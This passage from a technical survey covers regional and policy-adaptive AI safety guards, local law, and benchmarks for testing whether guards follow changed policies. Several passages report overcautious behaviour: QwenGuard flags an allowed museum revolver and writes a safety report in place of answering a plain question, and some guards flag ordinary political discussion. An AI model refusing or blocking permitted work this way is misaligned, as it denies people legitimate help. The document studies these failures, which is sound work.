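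The gap between Nemotron 3.5 and Qwen3Guard may partly reflect a real difference in cultural knowledge, but this test cannot show how much. A fair comparison would need prompts that local people wrote and labelled without help from either guard.

### Languages missing from the training data

A developer does not need training examples in every language. Joshi and colleagues trained versions of their guard on 2, 4, 6, 9 and 12 languages and tested each version on the same 17. The version trained only on English and Hindi averaged an F1 of 79.1% on their own prompts. Adding Arabic and Japanese, to make four fairly different languages, raised the average to 84.3%, and the next eight languages together added only one more point.

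These averages include the languages each version was trained on, so they make transfer look somewhat better than it is. The version trained on nine languages was not trained on eight of the 17, including Italian, Korean, Finnish and Hebrew. The researchers say it performed about as well on unseen languages as on the others.

Singh and colleagues found the same with Nemotron 3.5 on the LinguaSafe test. The guard scored 0.72 in both Vietnamese and Russian, which were not among its 12 training languages, and 0.71 in English. Most of this performance came from the base model, Gemma, which had already scored 0.68 in Vietnamese and 0.69 in Russian.

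All these languages have plenty of text online, so a base model has probably learned them well. Transfer to a language such as Burmese may be much weaker. Even a guard that interprets Vietnamese words correctly could fail to flag content that breaks Vietnamese taboos.

### LionGuard 2 in Singapore

Singapore is a good test of local training because much everyday writing there is in Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a text guard that the Singapore government built and now uses in its own services.

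It takes unusually little computing power to train. An OpenAI model converts each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. The developers leave that model unchanged and train only a small classifier, with 850,000 parameters, on the embeddings. The classifier scores six categories of harm, some at two levels of severity, and separately scores whether the text is unsafe at all. Retraining takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor. In an early experiment on Singlish, fine-tuning Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion parameters, took 16 hours on a data-centre chip, and the resulting model scored about the same on the developers' test set.

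The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums. Most of the others are public English examples, and about 2,000 are forum comments that a language model rewrote as questions to a chatbot. To label the texts, the developers compared six language models with six human annotators, chose the three models that best matched the annotators, and kept only the texts on which all three models agreed.

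These are the F1 scores on RabakBench, a test of Singaporean content:

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1% | 66.6% |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 69.6% | Not supported |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0% | 7.4% |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60.6% | 73.0% |

LionGuard 2 also led on the Chinese and Malay parts of the test. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the same researchers built both the model and RabakBench, using the same taxonomy. Still, its lead of more than 18 points in Singlish is too large for this to explain fully.

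Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, while training on public English data alone gave 45.3%. Using both gave 81.5%.

Translated data helped CultureGuard a lot but made LionGuard 2 worse. The LionGuard 2 developers had GPT-4o mini translate Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. Adding these translations to the Singlish data reduced F1 on the Tamil part of RabakBench from 50.9% to 23.1%. After reading some of the translations, the developers suspected that the model had softened the insults or misunderstood the context. The two results are compatible because NVIDIA translated ordinary English with a service that does not refuse harmful text, then discarded examples whose safety label changed when they were translated back into English. Slang from a Singaporean forum is much harder to translate, and the Singapore team does not describe a similar check. Anyone who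 translates training data should have native speakers read a sample of the translated harmful examples before using them.

LionGuard 2's advantage does not extend far beyond Singapore. On the prompts in SEA-SafeguardBench, its average AUPRC was 70.2, compared with 72.3 for OpenAI Moderation and 80.2 for Llama Guard 3. The test includes Thai, Burmese and Vietnamese, which LionGuard 2 was not designed for, so the result is not a criticism of the guard. But it shows that an operator cannot assume a guard built for one country will work in neighbouring countries.

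### TWGuard in Taiwan

Language is a smaller obstacle for Taiwan because several general guards already handle Mandarin. The difficulty is local slang, local politics, and the habit of mixing Mandarin with Taiwanese Hokkien. Chu and colleagues at the telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom built TWGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on text from Taiwan.

The developers took prompts that people had sent to a Taiwanese chatbot and the titles of posts on the gossip board of PTT, a popular online forum. Two general filters picked out suspicious items, and at least two people labelled each one. This produced only 669 unsafe prompts. To get more, they had a model without safety training turn safe prompts into unsafe ones, and people checked the results, which added 633. The final training set had 16,267 prompts, about 7% of them unsafe.

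They tested the guards on 665 other prompts from the same collection, of which 133 were unsafe:

| Guard | Unsafe prompts missed (of 133) | Safe prompts flagged (of 532) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 | 0.676 |
| TWGuard | 8 | 1 | 0.965 |

About 69% of the prompts that Llama Guard missed were gossip questions, a style Taiwanese internet users often use. The writer appears to ask for information but is making an offensive remark. In one example, the writer notes that gay people can now marry and asks how many years it will take for them to die out. The sentence contains no slur or threat, so a guard that wasn't trained on this convention may classify it as a question about demographics.

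In its strict mode, Qwen3Guard caught more unsafe prompts than Llama Guard but also flagged 21 safe ones, 18 of which concerned politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. This is ordinary political discussion in Taiwan but sensitive in some other Mandarin-speaking places.

The same test included the guard from the CultureGuard project. It had a lower F1 than both TWGuard and Qwen3Guard, even though its training data included more than twice as many Mandarin examples as TWGuard's entire training set. This is the closest thing to an independent test of culturally rewritten data, and it suggests that rewriting English examples is a poor substitute for collecting local ones.

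However, TWGuard's score of 0.965 is probably too optimistic. The training and test prompts came from the same sources, and 621 of the 669 naturally occurring unsafe prompts came from the gossip board, so the guard may partly have learned to recognise the board's style. For safe examples, the developers used prompts that the two general filters had scored low. These are likely to be easy cases, and any local insult that both filters missed would be labelled safe. Reassuringly, TWGuard also beat Llama Guard on ToxicChat, a test from a different source, by 0.645 to 0.538.

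For a developer with little money, the most useful finding is that the model needed few examples. A version trained on only 1,078 prompts, half of them unsafe and none of them generated, had an F1 of 0.956. It flagged about nine of the 532 safe prompts instead of one, which may be acceptable given how little data had to be labelled.

### Southeast Asia, India, the Arab world and Africa

Collecting real posts country by country is slow, so Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), who also built SEA-SafeguardBench, tried generating local examples from scratch in *SEA-Guard*. They started with a country, a cultural topic and an imaginary local person instead of an English example, then had a model trained on Southeast Asian text write a prompt to fit. Local details matter because customs differ even between neighbouring countries. For example, people in Myanmar bathe statues of the Buddha at the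 beginning of the new-year festival of Songkran, while people in Thailand do so at the end.

A model reasoned about each prompt ten separate times, and the developers averaged the ten verdicts to label it. This produced about 870,000 examples in each of eight languages. Thirty-two native speakers checked 100 examples each and rated 8% as poor in both wording and label, most of them in Burmese.

On taboo prompts in local languages, the largest SEA-Guard model had an AUPRC of 61.7, compared with 47.6 for Qwen3Guard and 32.4 for Llama Guard 4. But ShieldGemma 27B, a general guard from Google with more than twice as many parameters, reached 59.4. SEA-Guard led ShieldGemma by much more on replies, 73.2 to 58.2. Even the best score on taboo prompts is low, so nearly a million generated examples per language did not solve the problem. The developers also found that adding general safety data to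 the training set made the guard worse on cultural content.

Coverage is thinner elsewhere. The CultureGuard data includes Hindi for India and Arabic for the Arab world. Training on translated data raised F1 on the developers' own prompts from 59.0% to 83.5% in Hindi and from 56.5% to 84.1% in Arabic, and cultural rewriting then added 1.1 points in Hindi and 0.1 in Arabic. But India has many languages besides Hindi, and a single Arabic version has to serve both Morocco and Saudi Arabia, where people speak and live quite differently. None of the nine languages in CultureGuard or the 17 in PolyGuardPrompts is from sub-Saharan Africa.

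SEA-SafeguardBench leaves out Brunei, Cambodia, East Timor and Laos because its researchers could not find annotators there who met their requirements.

### What translation misses in pictures

The human-labelled image examples for Nemotron 3.5 were originally in English. Translating the prompts doesn't change the images, so a Hindi prompt in the training data may come with a picture that an annotator chose for an English prompt. Such examples teach the guard to read Hindi without showing it anything new about India.

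In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) made a Korean version of MM-SafetyBench, an English-language test that pairs pictures with harmful requests. They used a model to sort the requests, as in CultureGuard, and only 8–10% had any cultural content to adapt. The rest, on subjects such as bomb-making, needed only translation. For the culture-bound requests, they replaced foreign references with Korean ones, such as the royal tombs of the Silla kingdom, and used an image-editing model to change the pictures to match.

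They tested the effect on an assistant, Qwen3-VL 8B, using the part of the test they could adapt. The assistant gave harmful answers to 37.4% of the plainly translated requests and 40.1% of the adapted ones. The difference is small, and AI judges decided which answers were harmful. Because they tested an assistant and not a guard, the result shows only that local context can make a harmful request more effective.

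Adapting an English test can reveal only harms that already appear in it. Kim and colleagues therefore built a second set from Korean sources, starting with surveys of social issues and discussions on Korean websites. After people removed unsuitable suggestions, 533 topics remained. They include the May 18 uprising of 1980, which a model falsely linked to North Korea during testing, and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands. For each topic, the researchers found real pictures online, wrote requests about them, and generated artificial pictures from the requests. The public version contains only the artificial pictures, which avoids copyright and privacy problems.

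A guard developer could use the same method to gather training data, although people would have to label the pictures for the guard's own policy. None of the regional guards described here was trained this way. LionGuard 2, TWGuard and the CultureGuard model accept only text. SEA-Guard accepts pictures because its developers started from VLMs, but they trained it on text alone. It still improved at judging pictures paired with text. On prompts from VLGuard, the largest version had an AUPRC of 81.0, compared with 77.4 for the Gemma model it started from. But every image test the developers used was in English and unrelated to Southeast Asia, so they did not measure how well the guard handles pictures whose meaning is local.

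### New names under the same categories

Kim and colleagues criticise CultureGuard because it transforms English data and leaves most of it as plain translation. A related objection is that changing names and foods makes an example look Indian or Thai while an American taxonomy still determines what counts as harm. Joshi and colleagues concede that their rewriting model sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial edits. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. They also acknowledge that a fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific to one culture.

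The pipeline's handling of labels is a more serious problem than the taxonomy. The developers keep a rewritten example only if its new label matches the old one. Suppose an American prompt is harmless, but its Thai version would offend many people in Thailand. The example would be dropped if the four models labelled the Thai version unsafe, and kept as "safe" if they didn't, so the guard wouldn't learn that Thai and American views differ. The check protects against rewriting errors, but people from the target culture should review the examples that fail it, because the cultural differences are among them.

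The objection is weaker for the many harms that most societies recognise. Threats, for example, are harmful in any language, and training on translated text helped the guard detect far more of them. TWGuard also shows that a developer can improve a guard considerably while using an imported taxonomy. Chu and colleagues kept Llama Guard's categories and still raised F1 by 0.29. Most of what the original guard had missed was hate or sexual content in an unfamiliar form, so it needed local examples more than new categories.

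Local categories matter for content such as distortions of the May 18 uprising, which may not fit any category on an American list, but they can be too broad. Tasawong and colleagues told their annotators that content must be culturally appropriate for people in the country, by both tradition and regulation. Under that rule, a guard could block a discussion of same-sex relationships because most people in a country disapprove of it, regardless of the law there. A developer can reduce this risk by using a separate label for content that breaks only a local norm, so that the operator can treat it differently from hate or violence.

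## Writing local law and product rules as a policy

Few operators can afford to retrain a guard for every country. Most guards offer at least one way to change their verdicts without retraining: switching categories on or off, moving the threshold, or supplying rules in plain language. Operators usually need plain-language rules to apply local law, because legal bans tend to have exceptions.

### Three controls

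Switching off a category is the simplest control. A comparison in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* lists this option for both Llama Guard and LlavaGuard. LlavaGuard's operator can also edit the rules within its nine categories but cannot add a tenth category. A switch affects the whole category, so a museum that turned off the hate category to post Nazi election posters would also lose its check on racist comments underneath them.

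Moving the threshold makes a guard stricter or more lenient without changing what the rule means. ShieldGemma and Shieldstral both offer this control, and Zhu and colleagues list configurable confidence scores among the features of YuFeng-XGuard, a text guard from Alibaba. Lowering the threshold for hate will catch more borderline hate and raise more false alarms, but it won't enable the guard to recognise an insult to a king. Shieldstral's operator can also ask for strict or lenient judgement in the instruction that precedes the question. A numerical threshold is easier to tune because its effect on a labelled test set is predictable.

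Rules written in plain language can express policies that the other two controls cannot. One of the test policies in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* permits sexually suggestive images but prohibits the desecration of national symbols. No combination of LlavaGuard's switches could produce that policy, because none of its categories covers national symbols.

| Control | Guards that offer it | Main limit |
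|---|---|---|
| Switching categories | Llama Guard, LlavaGuard, Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard | Removes the whole category, including the parts the operator needs |
| Moving a threshold | ShieldGemma, Shieldstral, YuFeng-XGuard | Cannot add a rule or an exception |
| Rules in plain language | Nemotron 3.5, SingGuard, Shieldstral, SafeGuard-VL | The guard may not follow the text |

The same comparison describes OpenAI's moderation model as not customisable. An operator can still ignore one of its categories or apply a different cut-off to the scores it returns, but cannot give it a new rule.

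Supplying a policy can also remove protection by accident. In the template that Singh and colleagues published for Nemotron 3.5, a custom policy replaces the default list of 24 categories instead of adding to it. If an operator's policy covers only banned symbols, the guard is no longer instructed to check for self-harm. The operator can copy the missing rules into the policy or run the guard a second time with the default list.

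### Nazi symbols, national flags and minors

A statute rarely works as a policy in its original wording. The policy writer has to work out which fact decides whether something is legal, and then whether a guard model can detect that fact.

Section 86a of Germany's criminal code bans public use of the swastika and other symbols of certain outlawed organisations. The law aims to keep these symbols out of public life altogether. A briefing by the Bundestag's research service, *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen* (2025), explains that the offence does not require approval of the organisation, so a guard that flags only praise of Nazism would miss many violations.

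The first of two main exceptions covers content that clearly opposes the organisation. Courts apply it strictly. A viewer must recognise the opposition at first glance, so it isn't enough for opposition to be the most likely reading. Courts have allowed merchandise showing a crossed-out swastika or one being thrown in a bin. They rejected the exception for a caricature in which an Israeli soldier's reflection wore a swastika armband, partly because viewers needed time to work out what it meant. A policy should therefore test whether opposition is obvious at first glance. If it tests only whether the image opposes Nazism, a high score may mean only that the image probably does, which does not meet the legal test.

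The second exception covers use for civic education, art, research, teaching, reporting on current events or history, and similar purposes. Whether it applies depends partly on who is posting, so the same file could be legal on one account and criminal on another. In *Strafbarkeit nach § 86a StGB wegen Verwendens einer ein Hakenkreuz enthaltenden Karikatur* (2023), Bavaria's highest criminal court, the BayObLG, upheld the conviction of a member of the AfD, a German political party, who had shared someone else's drawing with about 13,000 Twitter followers. The drawing showed a woman in a dress bearing the EU flag, with a swastika on the lining. He was fined €750. The court did not decide whether the drawing was art, because artistic freedom protects creators and the people who bring their work to the public, such as museums and exhibition organisers, and he was neither.

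Rules about insulting the state depend on different facts. Germany has a law against disparaging the federal flag, and the Federal Constitutional Court held in *Bundesflagge* (1990) that artistic freedom does not generally rule out punishment under it. But on the same day, the court upheld a complaint about a conviction for distributing a parody of the national anthem. German courts weigh the insult against artistic freedom in each case, so a guard model can detect satirical pictures of the flag but should send them to a person for review.

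China's national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists "harming the national image" as a risk. The criterion is the effect on the country's reputation, and the list makes no exception for art or satire. A policy copied from it could flag the satirical picture.

Laws that protect minors depend on the audience. *Freedom of Expression under German Law* (Kaufmann, 2022) quotes Article 5 of Germany's constitution, which guarantees free expression but allows limits to protect young people. The Chinese standard requires a service suitable for minors to let guardians limit usage time, withhold paid services that minors are not legally competent to buy, and display content that is good for their health. A service unsuitable for minors must keep them out. Almost none of this is a job for a guard model, because it depends on the user's age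 rather than on what a picture shows.

### A museum photograph under three policies

Suppose a history museum posts a photograph of a 1932 election poster with a large swastika on it. The caption says the poster is part of a new exhibition on the end of German democracy. The product operates in Germany, in a country that does not ban the symbol, and in an imaginary country that bans it completely. The operator writes a short policy for each country.

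| Place | Policy |
|---|---|
| Germany | Flag any visible symbol of a banned Nazi organisation, even if the post does not approve of it. Allow it if opposition to the organisation is obvious at first glance, or if the account details and caption show that the post serves teaching, research, art or reporting on history. If the purpose is unclear, send the post to a reviewer. |
| Country with no ban | Flag posts that praise a hate movement, recruit for it or threaten people in its name. Allow the symbol on its own. |
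| Country with a total ban | Flag every visible Nazi swastika. There are no exceptions for art, teaching, news or history. |

Under the German policy, the guard should find the swastika and then check the exceptions. The first exception fails because a plain photograph of a poster does not show obvious opposition. The second applies because the product identifies the account as a museum's and the caption describes an exhibition, so the post is safe. The post is also safe in the country with no ban, because it doesn't praise or recruit for anything. In the country with a total ban, it is unsafe regardless of the museum's good purpose.

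Small changes to the post alter some of these verdicts:

| Version of the post | Germany | No ban | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum account, exhibition caption | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
| Private account, same photograph, no caption | Review | Safe | Unsafe |
| Private account, caption "time to bring this back" | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Museum account, swastika fully blurred | Safe | Safe | Safe |

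The second version is the hardest. A private person can have a lawful reason to post the photograph, because the German exception covers listed purposes, whatever the poster's profession. But the photograph doesn't reveal the reason, and the Bavarian case shows that sharing a symbol without a clear reason can be a crime. A human reviewer should look at the post, perhaps after asking the user why they posted it.

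Many guards return only "safe" or "unsafe", so they cannot send a post to a reviewer. One solution is to split the German policy into questions. With Shieldstral, the operator could ask "Does this image show a symbol of a banned Nazi organisation?" and then "Is opposition to that organisation obvious at first glance?" If the first answer is yes and the second is no, ordinary software checks the account type and either allows the post or sends it to a reviewer. The operator can test each question separately, and the guard does not have to decide what the law permits.

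The total ban needs careful wording too. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains use swastikas as religious symbols, so a rule against "any swastika" would flag photographs of temples. The word "Nazi" in the policy prevents this only if the guard can distinguish Nazi swastikas from religious ones.

### Facts missing from the content

The museum's identity was not in the picture, and the caption alone could not prove it. Many other legal rules depend on facts that even an accurate guard cannot find in an image or text, so another part of the product has to supply them.

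| Missing fact | Why it matters | Where it can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the uploader or viewer | Rules that protect minors | Account records or an age check |
| Consent of the person shown | An intimate picture can be lawful or abusive | Signed releases, complaints, or hash matching against reported images |
| Licence | A film still may be authorised or pirated | Licence records or claims from rights holders |
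| Purpose | Exceptions for art, teaching and news | A verified account type, a question at upload, or a reviewer |
| Viewer's location | Determines which country's policy applies | Account settings or network address |
| Size of the audience | Germany bans public use of the symbols | The post's privacy setting |

The BayObLG treated the tweet as public because the followers were a large group with no personal ties to one another. Sending the same drawing to one friend would be a different case, but a guard model would receive an identical file.

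The product can use these facts without giving them all to the guard. For example, if a viewer is under 18, the software can select the children's policy, so the guard doesn't need the viewer's age. To handle location, the operator can check an upload once under each country's policy, store the verdicts, and hide the post only in countries where the verdict is unsafe.

Facts the guard needs should go in the instructions, not in the content. Mistral gives Shieldstral separate fields for the two, so "This account belongs to a verified museum" should go in the instruction field. If the guard accepts the same sentence from a caption, anyone can claim the exception by typing it.

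These sources can also be wrong. People lie about their age, and a virtual private network can make a viewer in Berlin appear to be in Boston. The policy should state what happens when a fact is missing, as the German policy does for purpose.

### Categories built from laws and company rules

Writing policies country by country is slow, and several groups have tried to collect the rules in one place. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a taxonomy drawn from 16 policies from nine AI companies and eight government regulatory frameworks in the European Union, the United States and China. The taxonomy groups 314 narrow risk categories into 45 broader ones, then into 16, and finally into four.

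This method reveals gaps in lists that researchers compiled from earlier literature. The most complete of three existing safety tests covered 32 of the 45 broader categories, and another covered only 12. None of them covered non-consensual nudity or automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan.

AIR-Bench tests chat models, not guards. A model's main score is the percentage of the 5,694 risky text prompts that it refuses. The 22 models in the original test scored between 15% and 89%. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the test cannot show whether a model respects a legal exception. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that refusing everything may not be ideal, because countries and products have different requirements.

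The 314 categories give an operator a useful checklist of subjects for a policy, but the operator still has to look up the exceptions and where each rule applies. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that the taxonomy needs periodic updates and does not specify what risks might arise outside the institutions whose documents it used. One example would be a local insult that no regulator or company has written about.

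*SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) presents a video guard that receives its rules with each request and returns a separate verdict on each rule, with an explanation. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* describes those rules as coming from laws and platform policies. The SafeWatch data set has more than two million videos in six categories of harm.

In a long policy, a model may give a rule more or less weight depending on where it appears. Like SingGuard, SafeWatch can process each rule as a separate block, hidden from the others. To reduce the effect of order, it also gives every block the same position relative to the video. The order of the rules should then make no difference, so an operator can keep adding new laws to the end. But each exception has to be in the same block as its ban. A clause at the end of the policy saying "museums are exempt from all of the above"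 would have no effect on the blocks above it.

China has gone further and published an official list of risks for generative AI services. The standard took effect in November 2025 and names 31 risks:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
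| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, unauthorised use of a likeness, breach of privacy |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

The standard's guidance on assessment calls for classifiers that cover all 31 risks, but a guard cannot detect some of them from content alone. A picture does not show whether its subject agreed to appear, and a service's output does not show whether the company is using algorithms to gain an unfair advantage over competitors, which is one of the commercial risks. The guidance also calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every type of content the service generates. At least 90% of sampled output must be free of all the listed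 risks.

The guidance includes a second set of at least 500 questions that a general-purpose service should *not* refuse, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, culture and history. Without such a test, a developer could pass by blocking every mention of politics. Anyone writing a local policy could likewise keep a list of lawful local content that the guard must let through.

Ant Group was among the organisations that drafted the standard, which may help to explain the detailed political section in SingGuard's default taxonomy.

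### The censorship objection

A guard that enforces whatever rules it is given can enforce unjust ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of China's draft *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A policy-adaptive guard would enforce that rule just as it would enforce a rule against death threats. It would also make censorship faster and cheaper, because a government could ban a new slogan and have platforms removing it the same day, without retraining a model or hiring more censors.

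Democracies face the same problem on a smaller scale. *Signs and Symbols* (2023), an editorial on the German constitutional law site Verfassungsblog, calls section 86a "strange and disturbing" in its current form and practice. Its author came across the law in connection with a pro-Palestinian slogan and a Berlin demonstration that was broken up. A guard that enforced the broadest reading of the law would remove disputed political speech before any court had ruled on it.

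A fixed-policy guard has the same difficulty, since it applies its developer's views in every country and nobody can read those views in its weights. If an operator publishes a written policy, users can compare it with the statute and point out where it goes further than the law requires. The operator can still keep keyword lists and thresholds private to make evasion harder. But publishing a rule does not make it fair, and people can do little about China's list even though it is public.

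Another proposal is a core of rules that no local policy can switch off. *SHIELD* (2025), which describes a system that classifies requests before an assistant answers them, offers a simple way to build one. When several rules match, the system applies the most restrictive decision, so a rule that blocks hate speech overrides one that redirects misinformation. With a guard, the operator can run the core and the local policy separately and block anything that either one flags. This principle should not apply to exceptions within the local policy, because the ban on swastikas would then always override the museum's exemption.

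This kind of core stops a local policy from permitting too much, such as threats against a minority, but not from prohibiting too much, which is the objection. To prevent that, the core also needs *protected* content, such as peaceful criticism of a government or factual health information, that no local rule may block. A company can enforce these protections on a guard it hosts itself, but much less easily on one with downloadable weights, because whoever runs the model can delete the core. The company may also have to choose between dropping a protection and leaving the country.

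The last reply is a right of appeal. The Chinese standard requires services to accept complaints from users and the public and to set a time limit for handling them. It also calls for services to suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content, so repeated mistakes by a guard can get a user suspended. An appeal can correct a misreading, such as a history lesson flagged as propaganda, but it can't change the rule if the reviewer has to apply the same policy.

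A court can examine the rule itself. The defendant in the Bavarian case lost, but three courts heard the case, and the last one considered whether the conviction was compatible with freedom of expression and gave its reasons. When an operator removes a post because a guard model flagged it, the user has no comparable protection unless the operator says which rule it applied, has a person review the decision, and leaves the user free to go to court. Where the courts are not independent, the strongest remaining protection is for the operator to refuse to load the policy.

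## Testing whether a guard follows a changed policy

A guard that accepts a written policy may still return the verdict it would have given without one. Testers can detect this by keeping the image, changing the policy, and checking whether the verdict changes as it should. The museum's photograph of a Nazi election poster, for example, should be safe under the German policy and unsafe under the total ban. A guard that flags every swastika regardless of policy would be correct under the total ban, so testing with that policy alone would not expose it.

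A good test also includes policy changes that should not affect the verdict. If the operator adds a rule about tobacco, the verdict on the poster should stay the same. Without such cases, a guard could score well by becoming stricter whenever the policy gets longer.

### Five policies for the same pictures

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* introduced one such test, SafeEditBench. Its developers took unsafe pictures from LlavaGuard's test set and had Google's image editor change only the offending detail, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. This produced 62 pairs of nearly identical pictures. People then labelled every picture under each of the five policies that Gemini wrote. The most permissive policy forbids only threats, targeted harassment and fraud, and none of the pictures violate it. The strictest forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the pictures violate it.

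The score is F1 for four of the policies and accuracy for the most permissive one, under which nothing is unsafe. QwenGuard-7B, a guard from the LlavaGuard team built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models, scored 32.8 out of 100 overall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model with no guard training, scored 48.7. The best version that the SafeEditBench developers trained scored 49.4. These totals should be averages over the five policies, but averaging the published scores gives 36.1, 49.3 and 50.4, which doesn't change the order.

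QwenGuard wrongly flagged a picture of an antique revolver in what looked like a museum case, even though the policy allowed educational displays of weapons. Its explanation was that firearms break the policy. When the developers gave QwenGuard a street scene and a multiple-choice question about the number of incoming cars, it wrote a safety report on the street instead of answering. A model that has stopped following ordinary instructions is unlikely to follow a new policy, because a policy is also an instruction.

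The developers also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL):

| Training | 1 (most permissive) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SFT on policy 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on policy 1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| SFT on policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
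| RL on policy 4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| SFT on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| RL on policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model fine-tuned on the most permissive policy labeled everything safe. That was the correct label for every training picture, so training did not require the model to use the picture or the rules. Fine-tuning on policy 4 also lowered the score on policy 5 by 12 points, even though both policies are strict.

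Reinforcement learning did less damage, and the developers conclude that it reduces overfitting to one policy. That may be true, but it could also have done less damage because it changed the model less. Under the most permissive policy the right answer is always "safe", yet reinforcement learning on that policy raised accuracy only from 47% to 50%.

### Why these scores need care

SafeEditBench is very small, and its exact size is unclear. The paper reports 62 pairs, which would make 124 pictures, but another passage gives 128, and the accuracies under the most permissive policy fit a total of 118. With so few pictures, a handful of verdicts could explain why the best of the trained versions beat the untuned model. That version was also trained on pairs made with the same image editor as the test pairs. If the editor leaves traces, the model could have learned to treat edited pictures as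 safe.

A second problem is that F1 depends on the share of unsafe items. Suppose a guard catches 80% of unsafe pictures and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. Its F1 is 0.83 if 59% of the pictures are unsafe but 0.44 if 10% are, even though its error rates are the same. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores of 20.6 under policy 2 and 70.3 under policy 5 therefore don't show that it follows the stricter policy better.

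Another general-purpose model, GLM-4V-9B, shows the problem clearly. It scored 0 under the most permissive policy, which means it called none of the pictures safe. Under the strictest policy it scored 73.4, the highest of all the models in the main comparison, but a program that flagged every picture would score about 74.

If GLM-4V-9B also flagged nearly everything under the other policies, its scores imply about 8% of the pictures are unsafe under policy 2, 16% under policy 3 and 51% under policy 4. Most models' scores rise in the same order. The share of unsafe pictures explains the scores better than the developers' view that models do well under the conventional policies, 3 and 4, and badly under the extreme ones.

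### Counting pairs of verdicts

Song and colleagues avoided both problems in PolicyShiftBench, which counts changed verdicts directly. Its 2,000 cases pair 265 pictures with different sets of rules, seven or eight per picture on average. All but three of the pictures are safe under some sets of rules and unsafe under others. Half the cases are unsafe.

Each set contains one policy from each of seven categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods such as drugs, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text inside pictures. A picture is unsafe under a set if any of its seven policies blocks it. There are 28 policies in all, for settings such as a lingerie shop, a news archive, a children's channel and a region where cannabis is legal.

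The researchers had three VLMs answer factual questions about each picture, such as whether it shows alcohol or a medical setting, and took the majority answer as fact. Simple rules in code, rather than human labelers, then turned the facts into verdicts of safe or unsafe. For example, the halal/kosher policy blocks a picture that shows pork or an alcoholic drink. New policies are easy to add because the facts about the picture stay the same, but a policy can't depend on a fact the questions didn't cover. People who judged the cases without seeing the verdicts agreed with them 88% of the time on one half of the test and 90% on the other.

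The regional policies are crude. For example, Jewish dietary law permits wine that meets its requirements, so a kosher food site shouldn't copy the halal/kosher policy. This hardly matters for the test, because the guard's task is to apply the policy as written.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score. Cases that share a picture and a category form a group, and any two cases in a group whose correct verdicts differ form a pair. The guard gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right. Each group's score is the share of its pairs that the guard gets right, and the final score is the average over all groups.

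For example, if no other rule applies, the halal/kosher policy blocks a photograph of a glass of beer, while the Japanese and Indian policies allow it. This gives two pairs, each combining the halal/kosher policy with one of the other two. A guard that always allows the photograph is right under two of the three policies but scores 0, because it gets neither pair right. A guard that flags it under the halal/kosher policy and, wrongly, under the Indian one gets one pair right and scores 50. Tossing a coin would score 25 on average. Flagging everything would score 0, even though its F1 on this evenly divided test would be 67.

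The test has two halves. One uses 16 policies that also appear in the training data for the researchers' own guard, PolicyShiftGuard, and the other uses 12 that do not. The table gives results for each half:

| Model | Accuracy, 16 policies | Accuracy, 12 held-out policies | Shift score, 16 policies | Shift score, 12 held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
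| Llama Guard 4 | 52.0 | 50.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 44.6 | 49.9 | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 55.8 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| People | 88.0 | 90.0 | – | – |

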